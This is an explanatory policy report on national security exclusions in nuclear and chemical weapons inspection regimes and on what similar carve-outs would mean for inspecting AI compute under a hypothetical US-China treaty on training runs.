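# National security exclusions and the inspection of firms doing classified AI work

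## What is a national security exclusion, and why does it matter for AI?

A national security exclusion is a rule that lets a state keep an activity, a place or a piece of information out of an inspection system that it has otherwise accepted. The best-known example is in the United States' Additional Protocol with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an agreement that widens what a state reports to the agency and where the agency's inspectors may go. The United States may exclude activities of direct national security significance, along with the locations and information associated with them. Such exclusions are one kind of carve-out, which is any rule that lets a state withhold something, wholly or in part, from an agreement's reporting or inspections. No AI agreement with international inspections appeared to be in force as of mid-November 2026, so any claim about how a carve-out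 would work for AI is an inference from nuclear and chemical precedents, current law, defense contracts and published proposals.

Suppose an American company has a single data center with 100,000 AI chips. It uses 95,000 of them to train and serve a commercial model. The other 5,000 are in a locked hall, where staff with security clearances run a version of the same model for a secret military network. (This arrangement is plausible, since the Pentagon has signed agreements with several leading AI developers, though real classified systems are often in separate buildings.) Suppose also that the United States and China have a treaty limiting large training runs, and a foreign inspector asks to enter the data center. How much the inspector gets to see depends on what the treaty's exclusions cover and how strong they are.

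### Declarations and inspections

An inspection system starts from a declaration, a state's formal statement of the sites, equipment or activities that the agreement requires it to report. For the invented data center, the declaration might give the address, the number and type of chips, the power supply and the largest training run of the past year. Inspectors then make routine inspections, which are visits to declared sites on a regular schedule or under a selection rule. They count the chips, compare serial numbers with the list and read the meters to check whether the declaration is correct.

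Routine inspections of declared sites would not turn up a second data center that the state never declared. An agreement also needs challenge inspections, which someone requests because of a suspicion and which may take place at an undeclared site. The suspicion usually has to come from other sources, such as satellite pictures, purchase records or a defector. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for both routine and challenge inspections.

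Declarations, routine inspections and challenge inspections depend on one another. Routine inspectors need a declaration to compare their chip count with, and challenge inspections are needed to catch a state that accurately declares half its chips and hides the rest. The effect of a carve-out therefore depends on which of these it removes. If the treaty exempts the locked hall only from routine visits, a suspicious government can still ask for a challenge inspection. If the treaty also exempts the hall from declaration and challenge inspections, that government has no procedure left, and from outside it can't distinguish an undeclared hall that the exclusion lawfully covers from one that breaks the treaty.

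An inspector of AI compute (computing capacity, counted in chips or in arithmetic operations, abbreviated FLOP) would want to establish how many chips there are, what they run, and how large the training runs on them have been. Counting chips comes closest to traditional inspection, since chips are objects in racks with serial numbers and a heavy power draw. What they run is harder to establish. The same chip can train a new model in the morning and serve a finished one in the afternoon, and a visitor walking past the rack would notice nothing. The size of a training run follows from a multiplication:

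training compute = number of chips × operations per second that each chip sustains × seconds of running

An Nvidia H100 can plausibly sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in training. At that rate, the 95,000 commercial chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, and the 5,000 chips in the locked hall about 1.6 × 10²⁵. Although the hall holds only a twentieth of the chips, its quarterly capacity exceeds 10²⁵ operations, the level above which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The company may be telling the truth when it says the hall only serves a finished model, but an inspector who cannot look inside has to take its word that nobody trains a new one there.

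### What a carve-out covers

The American exclusion can apply to activities, locations or information, and what the inspector can learn about the hypothetical data center depends on which of these is excluded.

Suppose first that the treaty excludes an activity, "military use of AI". The exclusion then covers whichever chips are doing that work. If the armed forces need more capacity for a month, the company can move their computing onto its commercial chips, and those chips are exempt from inspection until the work ends. Outsiders can't set an upper limit in advance on how many chips become exempt this way.

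When an exclusion covers a place, its effect depends on its boundary. If the treaty excludes only the hall, at most 5,000 chips are exempt from inspection. Excluding the whole site would exempt all 100,000, along with the commercial training run that the negotiators set out to limit. It therefore matters a great deal who draws the boundary and whether the state can redraw it later.

When an exclusion covers information, the inspector can still enter a site and count what is there, but cannot learn particular facts. These could include the model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that determine how the model behaves), the text that military users type in, or the military customer's name.

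| What the carve-out covers | What the inspector could still check | Compute that could go unchecked in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Military activity, wherever it runs | Chips doing work that the state does not call military | 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the work stays in the hall, up to 3.1 × 10²⁶ if it spreads |
| The locked hall | The 95,000 commercial chips | Up to 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| The whole site | Nothing inside the fence | Up to 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
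| Information about the military work | The number of chips on the whole site and their power use | No uncounted chips, but up to 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of unconfirmed purpose |

These figures come from the invented case and may understate how much the narrower carve-outs cover. The secret network uses a version of the commercial model, so a government that reads "associated with" broadly could argue that the whole commercial training run, including its data and code, is associated with a military activity. Careful drafting might rule out that reading, but the argument is easier to make than it would be if the armed forces trained their own models from scratch.

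### How strong a carve-out is

A national security exclusion removes a data hall used for classified work from both declaration and inspection. If the state declares 95,000 chips in the rest of the building, the inspector can count 95,000 and find no discrepancy. The inspector may still wonder why the building has more cooling equipment than those chips need, but has no right to demand an explanation.

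Under managed access, the inspection goes ahead within agreed limits. Staff blank the screens and cover the racks, and two inspectors instead of six follow a marked route. They could leave with a count of 5,000 covered machines and a meter reading, but not know what the machines compute.

The state could also declare all 100,000 chips and accept a general duty to admit inspectors, but keep the right to refuse particular requests. When it refuses, the inspector learns less than managed access would have allowed, because nobody counts the chips. But unlike an exclusion, the refusals build up a record over several years. The other government knows where they happened and how many chips the state claimed to have there, and it can start refusing requests itself.

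Managed access to a hall of fixed size would probably weaken a treaty on large training runs only modestly. An outright exclusion of "military activity" could make the treaty's limit meaningless, because the state would decide for itself which runs the limit covered.

### Proof and secrecy

A state can have honest reasons for wanting the stronger forms, because the evidence that proves compliance may also reveal secrets. An hourly record of the hall's power use could show when military demand rises, perhaps just before an operation. Logs proving that the chips only answered queries could also show who sent them and how often. A rival that obtained the model's weights could copy the model or search it for weaknesses.

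The conflict is greater for some facts than for others. A chip count reveals little beyond the scale of a program, which a rival may already have estimated fairly well from satellite and trade data. Proof of what the chips have been running reveals far more, and it is also the evidence most needed for a treaty on training.

American officials have spoken both for and against openness with China about AI. On 20 September 2026, after talks in New York with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called it very important to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers, according to KBC's *US and China discuss AI safety plan ahead of Trump-Xi summit*. Six days later President Trump told reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Bessent was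 speaking of a mechanism for reporting incidents, while Trump was worried about a technological lead, which he put at a year or more. Neither was discussing inspectors. But an inspector in a data center would put commercial secrets at risk along with military ones, so Trump's objection would apply even to a company that did no classified work.

### The position in November 2026

The United States has a domestic arrangement with outside checks, but it depends on companies keeping their promises. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's preferred term for AI. Under the accord, each company is to run internal controls on its models, have an internal team check those controls, work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee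 in charge. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that it cannot be enforced in court, although the text leaves room for later laws to adopt the same measures.

The accord also creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out. A foreign government can't check anything through an auditor who reports to a company's own board. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, were among those who attended the White House meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times. Their companies own many of the data centers that an inspector of compute would need to visit.

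After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the White House announced a US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral channel for incidents, in a fact sheet quoted by The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would warrant using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, soon wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", in a post reproduced by Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. An international inspectorate would be hard to reconcile with that position.

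Bessent gave more detail about the dialogue in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Officials can compare test methods without entering each other's data centers. On 16 November, VOA (2026), drawing on Reuters, reported that the alert channel was not yet operational and that the two sides still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

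Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the two-day summit of Asia-Pacific leaders there. They announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, though the Chinese readout included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI. Xi called on both countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. He did not single out weapons in the remarks reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

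The military part came from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed on it. In the same interview, he spoke first of human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then of both sides agreeing that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The second version is narrower and would leave many smaller decisions to machines. No written statement from the talks contains the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

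The Shenzhen summit achieved little more on nuclear weapons, even though their inspection has a long history. The American, Chinese and Russian leaders jointly declared that a nuclear war must never be fought. They announced no arms control talks, and Vladimir Putin acknowledged that nobody would have to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

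Neither Bessent's reported remarks on military AI nor Xi's on human control mentioned inspection. A promise to keep humans involved would be difficult to inspect because the evidence lies in command procedures and in software on secret networks, where a government would be quickest to invoke a national security exclusion. Even a full count of the country's chips would not show whether a person had approved a strike.

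## How does the US exclusion from IAEA inspection work?

The American exclusion dates from 1967, when governments were negotiating the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). The draft treaty required states without nuclear weapons, but not those that already had them, to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear work. Safeguards are the accounts, measurements and inspections the agency uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community objected that inspectors would disrupt their companies' plants and learn trade secrets, while American competitors would face no inspections. By late 1967 the dispute had become a serious obstacle to the treaty, according to the State Department's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*.

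President Lyndon Johnson answered on 2 December 1967 that the United States was not asking any country to accept safeguards that it would refuse for itself. He offered to let the IAEA apply its safeguards to all American nuclear activities, "excluding only those with direct national security significance." Britain made a similar offer two days later. West Germany and Japan both publicly stressed the offers' importance, and the State Department credits the offers with helping to bring the main industrial countries into the treaty.

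Johnson could attach the exclusion because the NPT recognized the United States as a nuclear-weapon state and didn't require it to accept any safeguards, so any inspections it allowed were a concession. The non-nuclear states wanted their nuclear industries to compete on equal terms. Inspections of American civil plants could give them that, but inspections of warhead factories would not have helped their reactor builders compete.

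### The Voluntary Offer

Johnson's promise became a formal safeguards agreement, the Voluntary Offer, which the United States and the IAEA signed in 1977 and brought into force on 9 December 1980. Under it, the United States gives the IAEA a list of facilities not associated with activities of direct national security significance, and the IAEA chooses which of them to place under safeguards. The United States can later remove a facility from the list if its work comes to have direct national security significance, and can move nuclear material from a listed facility to an unlisted one.

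The first list had more than 200 facilities. In early 1981 the IAEA chose three of them for full safeguards: two working commercial reactors and a plant that made reactor fuel. Cost was a major reason it chose so few. Negotiators had realized a decade earlier that there would be as many eligible American and British facilities as facilities in all the non-nuclear states, so full inspections everywhere would have doubled the safeguards budget. Australia proposed that the IAEA concentrate on plants of advanced design and those most sensitive in international competition. Until 1988 the agency changed its selection about every two years, usually choosing one fuel plant and two reactors.

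Inspectors reached some sensitive technology this way. Between 1983 and 1985, they had limited unannounced access to the halls of a gas centrifuge plant that the Energy Department was developing at Portsmouth, Ohio, to enrich uranium. The department cancelled the project in June 1985, and the plant came off the list after the nuclear material left.

In 1993 President Clinton offered to place nuclear material that the United States no longer needed for defense under IAEA safeguards. The IAEA began to safeguard highly enriched uranium at the Y-12 Plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and plutonium at the Hanford Site in Washington State. From then until at least 2004, the US government requested every IAEA inspection in the country, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004). Because the United States openly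 had a nuclear weapons program, the agency had little reason to spend money looking for a secret one there.

### What the Additional Protocol added

After the 1991 Gulf War, the world learned that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons program, partly near facilities the IAEA was inspecting. The agency's member states responded with a Model Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's board approved in 1997. States that adopt it must declare research on the nuclear fuel cycle, uranium mines, the manufacture of centrifuge parts, and trade in nuclear equipment, in addition to nuclear material. Inspectors may also visit more places, often at a day's notice.

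Many non-nuclear states again urged the United States to accept what it was asking of them, and it again agreed on condition that it could exclude national security activities. It signed its Additional Protocol on 12 June 1998, and the agreement entered into force on 6 January 2009, according to the IAEA. Nuclear-weapon states may choose which provisions of the model protocol to accept. Britain, for example, accepted only a limited version of the article on wide-area environmental sampling. The United States accepted the whole text and added a national security exclusion and a special right to managed access. Linton Brooks, who ran the agency responsible for American nuclear warheads, told the Senate committee that no other nuclear-weapon state (a group that includes China) had accepted the entire model.

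The other states gained the same kind of commercial parity as in 1967, but it now also covered equipment makers and research laboratories. The IAEA gained a cooperative country where it could develop methods to use elsewhere. The agency can also ask for American import records and compare them with what another country says it exported to the United States.

American officials claimed that another benefit of signing was that it persuaded other states to sign. By March 2004, 81 states had signed protocols. By 2018, 133 had brought them into force, according to the *Additional Protocol* page of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American civil nuclear plants. It is unclear from these totals how many states would have joined anyway, but the American commitment likely had some influence, because non-nuclear governments had asked for it during the negotiations.

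### Articles 1.b and 1.c

The exclusion, in Article 1.b, lets the United States set the protocol aside wherever it decides that applying the protocol would give the IAEA access to activities of direct national security significance, or to locations or information associated with them. Article 1.c lets the United States use managed access to protect the same activities, locations and information.

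The United States has sole discretion over whether an activity qualifies for the exclusion, as the State Department explained to the Senate in *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002). Article 18 defines the protocol's technical terms, such as "site" and "nuclear material", but the department does not list "direct national security significance" among them. Brooks testified that the government could invoke the exclusion "unilaterally and without explanation" and that the IAEA had no right to question it.

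The IAEA knew this before the protocol took effect. On 30 April 2002, Kenneth Brill, the American ambassador in Vienna, wrote to the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, that the United States would make "full and repeated use" of both provisions and did not have to justify doing so to anyone. The IAEA did not reply. Senate staff later asked in Washington and Vienna whether anyone had objected to the letter and found no sign that anyone had. The committee recommended that the Senate consent to the protocol on the understanding that it would work as the letter described.

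The exclusion first takes effect when the United States chooses which locations to declare to the IAEA. Most of the IAEA's rights of access under the protocol apply to declared locations, so leaving a location out usually removes the right to visit it as well. Under the State Department's test, the United States declares an activity only if it is unclassified and officials conclude that they can give inspectors enough access, using managed access if necessary, to verify the declaration.

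This test should make American declarations easy to confirm, but it guarantees that they are incomplete. The Bush administration told the Senate committee that the protocol's purpose in a nuclear-weapon state is not to check that a declaration is complete. If an AI treaty copied the test, the United States could lawfully omit the locked hall in the earlier example from its declaration.

The IAEA can also ask to visit places the state has not declared. Under Article 5.c, it may name any location for environmental sampling, in which inspectors collect material such as dust or soil and look for traces of nuclear work. This is the protocol's nearest equivalent to a challenge inspection. But the United States has said it will refuse any visit that would expose activities of direct national security significance, and that it intends to refuse such sampling at every current or former nuclear weapons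 production site.

An inspector who notices a gap in the American declaration has few grounds for seeking access. The protocol lets the IAEA seek access to resolve a question or an inconsistency in a state's declaration, but Brill's letter stated that the agency would judge such questions only by whether the information on civil nuclear activities was complete, correct and consistent. On that reading, leaving a military site out of the declaration can't count as an inconsistency, even if the site is obvious in satellite images.

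### Managed access under the protocol

Every state with an Additional Protocol can use managed access under Article 7 to protect commercial secrets, meet safety requirements or stop knowledge of weapons technology from spreading. Only the nuclear-weapon states' agreements can go further, and Article 1.c of the US agreement also allows managed access for national security. Brooks described managed access under Article 1 as "more robust" than under Article 7.

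The United States and the IAEA set out what it might involve in a Subsidiary Arrangement, a technical supplement that they signed on the same day as the protocol. American hosts may:

- remove sensitive papers from offices;
- cover sensitive displays, stores and equipment;
- cover computers and electronic systems in particular;
- log off computers and turn off devices that display data;
- restrict the inspectors' instruments and environmental samples to the purpose of the visit;
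- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to certain parts of the site.

The Senate committee called this list illustrative, so American hosts may use other measures too. A nuclear inspector can tolerate many of these restrictions, because it is still possible to weigh a uranium container when the computer screens are blank. The same restrictions would hinder an AI inspector far more, because the inspector would need to examine the computers themselves.

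Officials choose between managed access and exclusion based on whether they think managed access will protect the secret. The State Department gave the example of an installation that does both unclassified civil nuclear work and national security work. The United States may admit inspectors if staff can show them the civil part without exposing the rest. The Defense Department expected to use managed access rarely. Its witness at the Senate hearing, Mark Esper, foresaw using it only at sites that the Energy Department declared and where the military also had something to protect.

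### How Congress made the exclusion compulsory

The right to refuse inspectors left the president free to admit them, but Congress limited that freedom in December 2006, when it passed the act implementing the protocol in US law. In the act's findings (*22 USC 8101*), Congress describes the protocol as completely voluntary and states that the United States "will not allow any inspection activities" involving locations, information or activities of direct national security significance. Congress also adopts the principles in Brill's letter.

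The binding prohibition is in section 8161 of the U.S. Code's title on *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*. No current or former Defense or Energy Department location, site or facility of direct national security significance may be declared or inspected under the protocol. Nobody may give the IAEA information of direct national security significance about a location associated with the two departments' activities. Under the same section, nothing in the act permits anyone to disclose classified information to the IAEA.

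Officials must still judge which locations have direct national security significance. But once they decide that a Defense or Energy Department location does, the statute appears to rule out managed access there, even though Article 1.c of the protocol would allow it. An administration that wanted to give inspectors more access would have to draw the location's boundary more tightly or ask Congress to change the law.

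The US can exclude a secret program at a weapons site and still declare other activities there. The first US declaration covered some nuclear activities at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the two laboratories that design nuclear warheads, according to GAO's *Managing Sensitive Information* (2009). (The GAO, or Government Accountability Office, audits the government for Congress.) The draft declaration even gave the building and vault numbers for highly enriched uranium at Y-12.

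Congress set even stricter limits on environmental sampling. Sections 8152 and 8153 prohibit it anywhere in the United States, including at civil sites, unless the president reports to Congress that the proposed sampling meets three conditions. The sampling must be necessary to improve the IAEA's ability to find undeclared activities in a non-nuclear state, and it must not expose anything of direct national security significance. The United States must also either have had enough opportunity to consult the agency or have requested the sampling.

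Section 8154 then narrows the meaning of "necessary". Sampling doesn't qualify merely because it would help the IAEA by "setting a good example" or by building political support for sampling elsewhere. This restriction is striking because the government had justified the whole protocol largely by the example it would set. Congress accepted paperwork and escorted visits for that purpose, but not sampling, which might reveal what a weapons site had once made.

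When an inspection goes ahead, the U.S. Code's *Protection of National Security Information and Activities* requires American officials to stay with the inspectors at all times. It also bars inspectors who are nationals of countries that the US government designates as sponsors of terrorism. The president must also reassess, at least every five years, whether inspections could expose secrets at the sites open to inspectors.

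These provisions concern only the Additional Protocol, so they would not apply to an AI treaty. But they show that Congress can require the use of a permission that diplomats negotiated. To understand how an American carve-out for AI would work in practice, a foreign government would need to read the implementing law as well as the treaty.

### Who decides

The president retains final authority, but the department or agency whose secrets are at risk normally decides whether to invoke the exclusion. A presidential directive of February 2008 designates six agencies to run the protocol: the Departments of Energy, Defense, Commerce and State, the Central Intelligence Agency and the NRC. Any of them with national security interests to protect can invoke the exclusion.

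The Defense Department's public procedure, *Application of the National Security Exclusion to the Agreements* (2019), gives the initial decision on what to exclude to the department's components, such as the Army or a defense agency, which apply their own security requirements. Each component reports its exclusions to the department's Nuclear Treaty Manager, who checks them and combines them into a single list. The manager sends the list to the Commerce Department, which assembles the national declaration, and sends copies to two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. If another agency disagrees, the dispute goes through separate interagency procedures.

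The instruction defines "direct national security significance" very broadly. The term covers any current or former space that the department has owned, leased, funded or used in connection with national security or homeland defense. It includes research, maintenance, supply, infrastructure and personnel, and the associated information can be unclassified. The department can also exclude somebody else's facility if its proximity to or association with a defense site could give the IAEA access to what the department wants to protect.

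If a component lacks essential information about a facility during its review, it must exclude the facility until the information arrives. If officials can't settle a disagreement before an inspection, the department's representatives must apply the exclusion. A component may also withdraw something the United States has already declared, for a fixed period or indefinitely, because of a new threat, purchase or operation.

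Brooks assured senators in 2004 that the exclusion was "not a national inconvenience exemption". The Defense Department tells its staff to use managed access as far as possible during inspections and to invoke the exclusion where that would not be enough. But a rule that excludes a facility because its file is incomplete protects the department from the consequences of its own delays as well as from foreign inspectors, and it gives officials no reason to complete the file quickly.

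The exclusion doesn't apply to American government property abroad, where any protection depends on agreements with the host country.

### One contractor's path through the rules

Suppose a private company makes centrifuge parts for a civil uranium enrichment plant and, in another part of the same factory, develops a component for a secret Defense Department project. The protocol requires the United States to declare the scale of such manufacturing, so the company has to report to the government. The IAEA may then ask to visit the declared factory, which creates a problem for the Defense Department.

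Clause 252.204-7010 of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Pentagon's rulebook for contracts, requires a contractor to notify the Defense Department when it has to report activities under the protocol. The notice goes to the program manager, the official in charge of the military project.

The DFARS section *National security exclusion* then gives the program manager two options. One is to carry out a security assessment to determine whether and how the IAEA could have access. The other is to send the treaty office of the relevant component or agency a written justification for excluding the location. Both current and former activities can support an exclusion.

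The government decides whether to declare the factory, using facts the company supplies. If the assessment shows that locked doors and an agreed route for inspectors would protect the secret project, the component can approve the declaration. The company's civil production then appears in the US declaration to the IAEA, and its managers have to be ready for inspectors. If the component decides these measures wouldn't be enough, the factory goes on the Nuclear Treaty Manager's list of exclusions. Commerce then leaves it out of the declaration, and the IAEA never receives the company's report.

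The agencies have little time for their reviews. Companies must send their annual forms to Commerce by 31 January, according to the NRC, and the United States must update its declaration by 15 May, 104 days later in a non-leap year. Congress must receive a list of additions and removals at least 60 days before the update goes to the IAEA, under the U.S. Code's *Reports* provisions. That leaves the agencies at most 44 days, although the Defense Department allows its components 60 days for their reviews. If a component still lacks essential facts when its review ends, it must exclude the factory for the time being.

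The question of exclusion can come up again even after the factory has been declared. If the IAEA asks to visit, the government notifies the owner in writing and assembles a team of officials to accompany the inspectors. If a Defense Department member of the team concludes that managed access won't protect the secret project, that member must withhold agreement and request an exclusion.

The DFARS rule applies only to activities that the protocol makes reportable, so it does not cover an ordinary AI data center. But a rule for AI could easily copy its design. The program manager who writes the justification works for the customer that wants secrecy, and under a similar AI rule that person might be the official buying the model.

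### What the public record contains

The public got its clearest view of an American declaration when the government published one by mistake. On 5 May 2009 President Obama sent Congress the draft of the first declaration, which listed hundreds of nuclear sites and activities, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2009). Two days later the Government Printing Office put all 266 pages on its website. The federation, a nonprofit group, noticed the document on 1 June and posted a copy. The printing office took its copy down after journalists began asking about it.

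The GAO found that the leak resulted from poor instructions and unfamiliar security labels at several offices. Officials from Energy, Commerce and the NRC told its auditors that the leak didn't appear to have harmed national security. Their agencies and the Defense Department had checked the list beforehand for information of direct national security significance, and most of its contents were already public in scattered form. The officials still thought that gathering everything into one document had made it sensitive. A full list of a country's AI data centers could be sensitive for the same reason, even if every address on it were already known.

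The United States sent the final version of its list of declared nuclear facilities to the IAEA on 3 July 2009, two days before its 180-day deadline, and must now update it every year. Copies of the draft were still online in 2017, according to *List of U.S. nuclear facilities declared to the IAEA under Additional Protocol* (2017) by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent nuclear experts. The IPFM urged other governments to let the IAEA publish their lists too. The US draft shows which places the country was willing to declare, but not which ones officials had removed before compiling it.

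There appears to be no readily available official total of IAEA visits under the American protocol, or of uses of the exclusion. The NRC's public guidance explains how a visit works but doesn't give a count. Exclusions are hard to make public because a list of excluded places would help a foreign intelligence service decide where to look. The Senate committee expected that even notices to Congress about locations removed from the declaration might sometimes be classified. Those notices also wouldn't cover locations that were never included in the declaration.

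An annual count would reveal much less than a list of names, but would still show whether use of the exclusion was growing. Without a count, outsiders can't tell whether officials have applied the exclusion to a few laboratories or to hundreds of contractors. The Defense Department's instruction is worded broadly enough to allow wide use, but this doesn't establish that wide use has occurred.

### A precedent with no American limit to enforce

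The IAEA accepted the exclusion because it wasn't trying to find out whether the United States had nuclear weapons. The State Department told the Senate that the IAEA knew there would be undeclared nuclear material and activities in the country, some at locations in the civil nuclear program. The Voluntary Offer also does not limit how the United States uses its nuclear material.

The Additional Protocol contains no arms control or disarmament undertaking by the United States, so the exclusion never hid a possible American breach of one. Under an AI agreement that capped training runs, an exclusion could hide a breach, because military data centers would be among the likeliest places to break the cap. Each side would want to know whether the other was complying. The nuclear record therefore contains no evidence of how other governments would react to an American exclusion from such an agreement's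 inspections.

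## What do other treaties and AI laws let states withhold?

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer precedent for an AI agreement than the American nuclear exclusion, because it imposes the same ban on the United States as on every other member. No member may develop, make, stockpile or use chemical weapons, so a place hidden from inspectors could conceal a breach. The convention took effect in 1997 and had 193 member states in December 2025, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies armaments. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends the inspectors, and by 2023 it had verified the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared.

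Nuclear safeguards agreements let states without nuclear weapons remove submarine fuel from safeguards for a time. Some arms control treaties allow inspections only at sites on an agreed list. The EU's AI Act exempts military uses.

### Chemical weapons: inspection anywhere, under managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention has no general national security exclusion. Its article on inspections, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, lets any member request a challenge inspection of "any facility or location" on another member's territory. The Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, made up of 41 governments, has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It can do so only if three-quarters of all its members (31 votes) find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the requesting state nor the state to be inspected takes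 part in the decision.

Absences and abstentions therefore help the government requesting an inspection, as Masahiko Asada, a scholar of international law, pointed out in *The challenge inspection system of the Chemical Weapons Convention*. He concluded that an inspection would follow a request almost automatically. The convention exempts no type of site, sets no quota on inspections and gives the accused government no right to refuse one.

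The accuser also draws the boundary of the site. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* requires the boundary to run at least ten metres outside any building and forbids it from cutting through an existing security fence. The host can propose a different boundary, but it must include everything the accuser asked for. In the invented data center, an accuser suspicious of the locked hall would have to name at least the whole building, and the host could not narrow the request to the commercial side.

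The host learns which site the accuser has named at least 12 hours before the inspectors land, and if it disputes the site's boundary, it can keep them out for up to 108 hours after they land. While they wait, the inspectors watch the exits, photograph the traffic and may search departing vehicles, though not people or their private cars. Four and a half days may not be enough time to strip a chemical plant of its equipment and residues. In a data center, the chips would probably still be there, but operators could stop a training run within minutes and erase the logs, and an employee could carry the model's weights out on a drive.

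Once the inspectors are inside, managed access applies. The host must allow "the greatest degree of access", subject to any constitutional rules on property and searches. It may take the measures it needs to protect national security, but not to conceal a breach. If it withholds anything, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion another way, for instance by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

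The permitted measures include covering equipment and logging off computers, much as in the American arrangement with the IAEA. Two others could be more useful for AI. The host can limit the analysis of a sample to whether it contains a listed chemical, which keeps the recipe secret. It can also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings, or parts of a sensitive building, at random. If a tenth of the machines in the locked hall were breaking a treaty, a random pick of 20 would miss all of them only about 12 percent of the time. This assumes that inspectors could recognize a violation on a machine they were allowed to examine, which is the harder problem.

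If a host obstructs an inspection, there will be a record of it, because the inspectors' final report must assess how much access and cooperation they received. The report goes to every member state.

### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

No member has ever used this right. In July 2025 the OPCW's director-general confirmed in *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) that no state had requested a challenge inspection since 1997. Robert Mathews, who helped draft the convention for Australia, said some people had expected at least three or four a year.

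Jonathan Tucker, in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2001), asked why the United States had publicly accused Iran of keeping chemical weapons but never requested an inspection there. He suggested that Washington might not want to disclose its intelligence, or might fear that Iran would demand an inspection in return. Both reasons would also apply to AI inspections. A government that had learned of a secret training run from an informant would hesitate to put its evidence in a formal request, and one with classified data centers of its own would expect the other side to request an inspection of them.

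Tucker also warned that the right would become harder to use the longer it went unused, because a first request would look more hostile with each passing year. China, Cuba, India, Iran, Pakistan and Russia were already arguing that an accuser had to exhaust every form of consultation before making a request, although the convention doesn't require that.

Members have used other procedures instead. The OPCW has sent improvised missions to Syria, Iraq, Ukraine, Britain and elsewhere, with the host's consent or by decision of the OPCW's governing bodies. In November 2026 Britain accused Russia of using riot control agents in Ukraine and called for the OPCW to identify those responsible, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*.

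Syria shows how much can stay hidden in the meantime. It joined in 2013, and observers thought the OPCW had seen its declared program eliminated by 2016. The United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons* reported that, a year after the Assad government fell, a UN official told the Security Council that more than 100 sites might have been involved in addition to the 26 Syria had declared. The new government's cooperation made access to them possible. The unused right may still have deterred some cheating elsewhere, but nobody can measure that.

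Routine inspections happened often, and the hosts gradually tightened the terms. Tucker reported that within four years host officials had won the right to copy everything in an inspector's notebooks, laptop and cameras. American officials drew the boundaries of chemical plants so narrowly that inspectors could not verify the absence of banned chemicals. Tucker was a critic describing the early years, but his account suggests that managed access can shrink in practice without any change to the treaty's wording.

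### The president's power to refuse

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention left out a right to refuse inspections, but Congress added one in the 1998 act that put the convention into American law. Under the act, codified in *Title 22* of the U.S. Code, the president "may deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States" after determining that the inspection may threaten national security interests. This power covers both routine and challenge inspections. The president must act consistently with the aim of eliminating chemical weapons, but the section does not require the president to give reasons or offer the inspectors an alternative.

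The act creates a second obstacle for challenge inspections. If the owner of a site withholds consent, the government must obtain a criminal search warrant from a judge, based on probable cause, and must show the judge any evidence that the accusing state has supplied. Under a similar rule for AI, if the owner of a private data center refused entry, an American judge would have to find a foreign government's intelligence convincing before inspectors could go in. Another provision, *22 USC 6724*, keeps research data out of inspections unless the convention requires it. Research data is a side matter when inspecting a chemical plant, but at an AI developer it would include the records of training runs.

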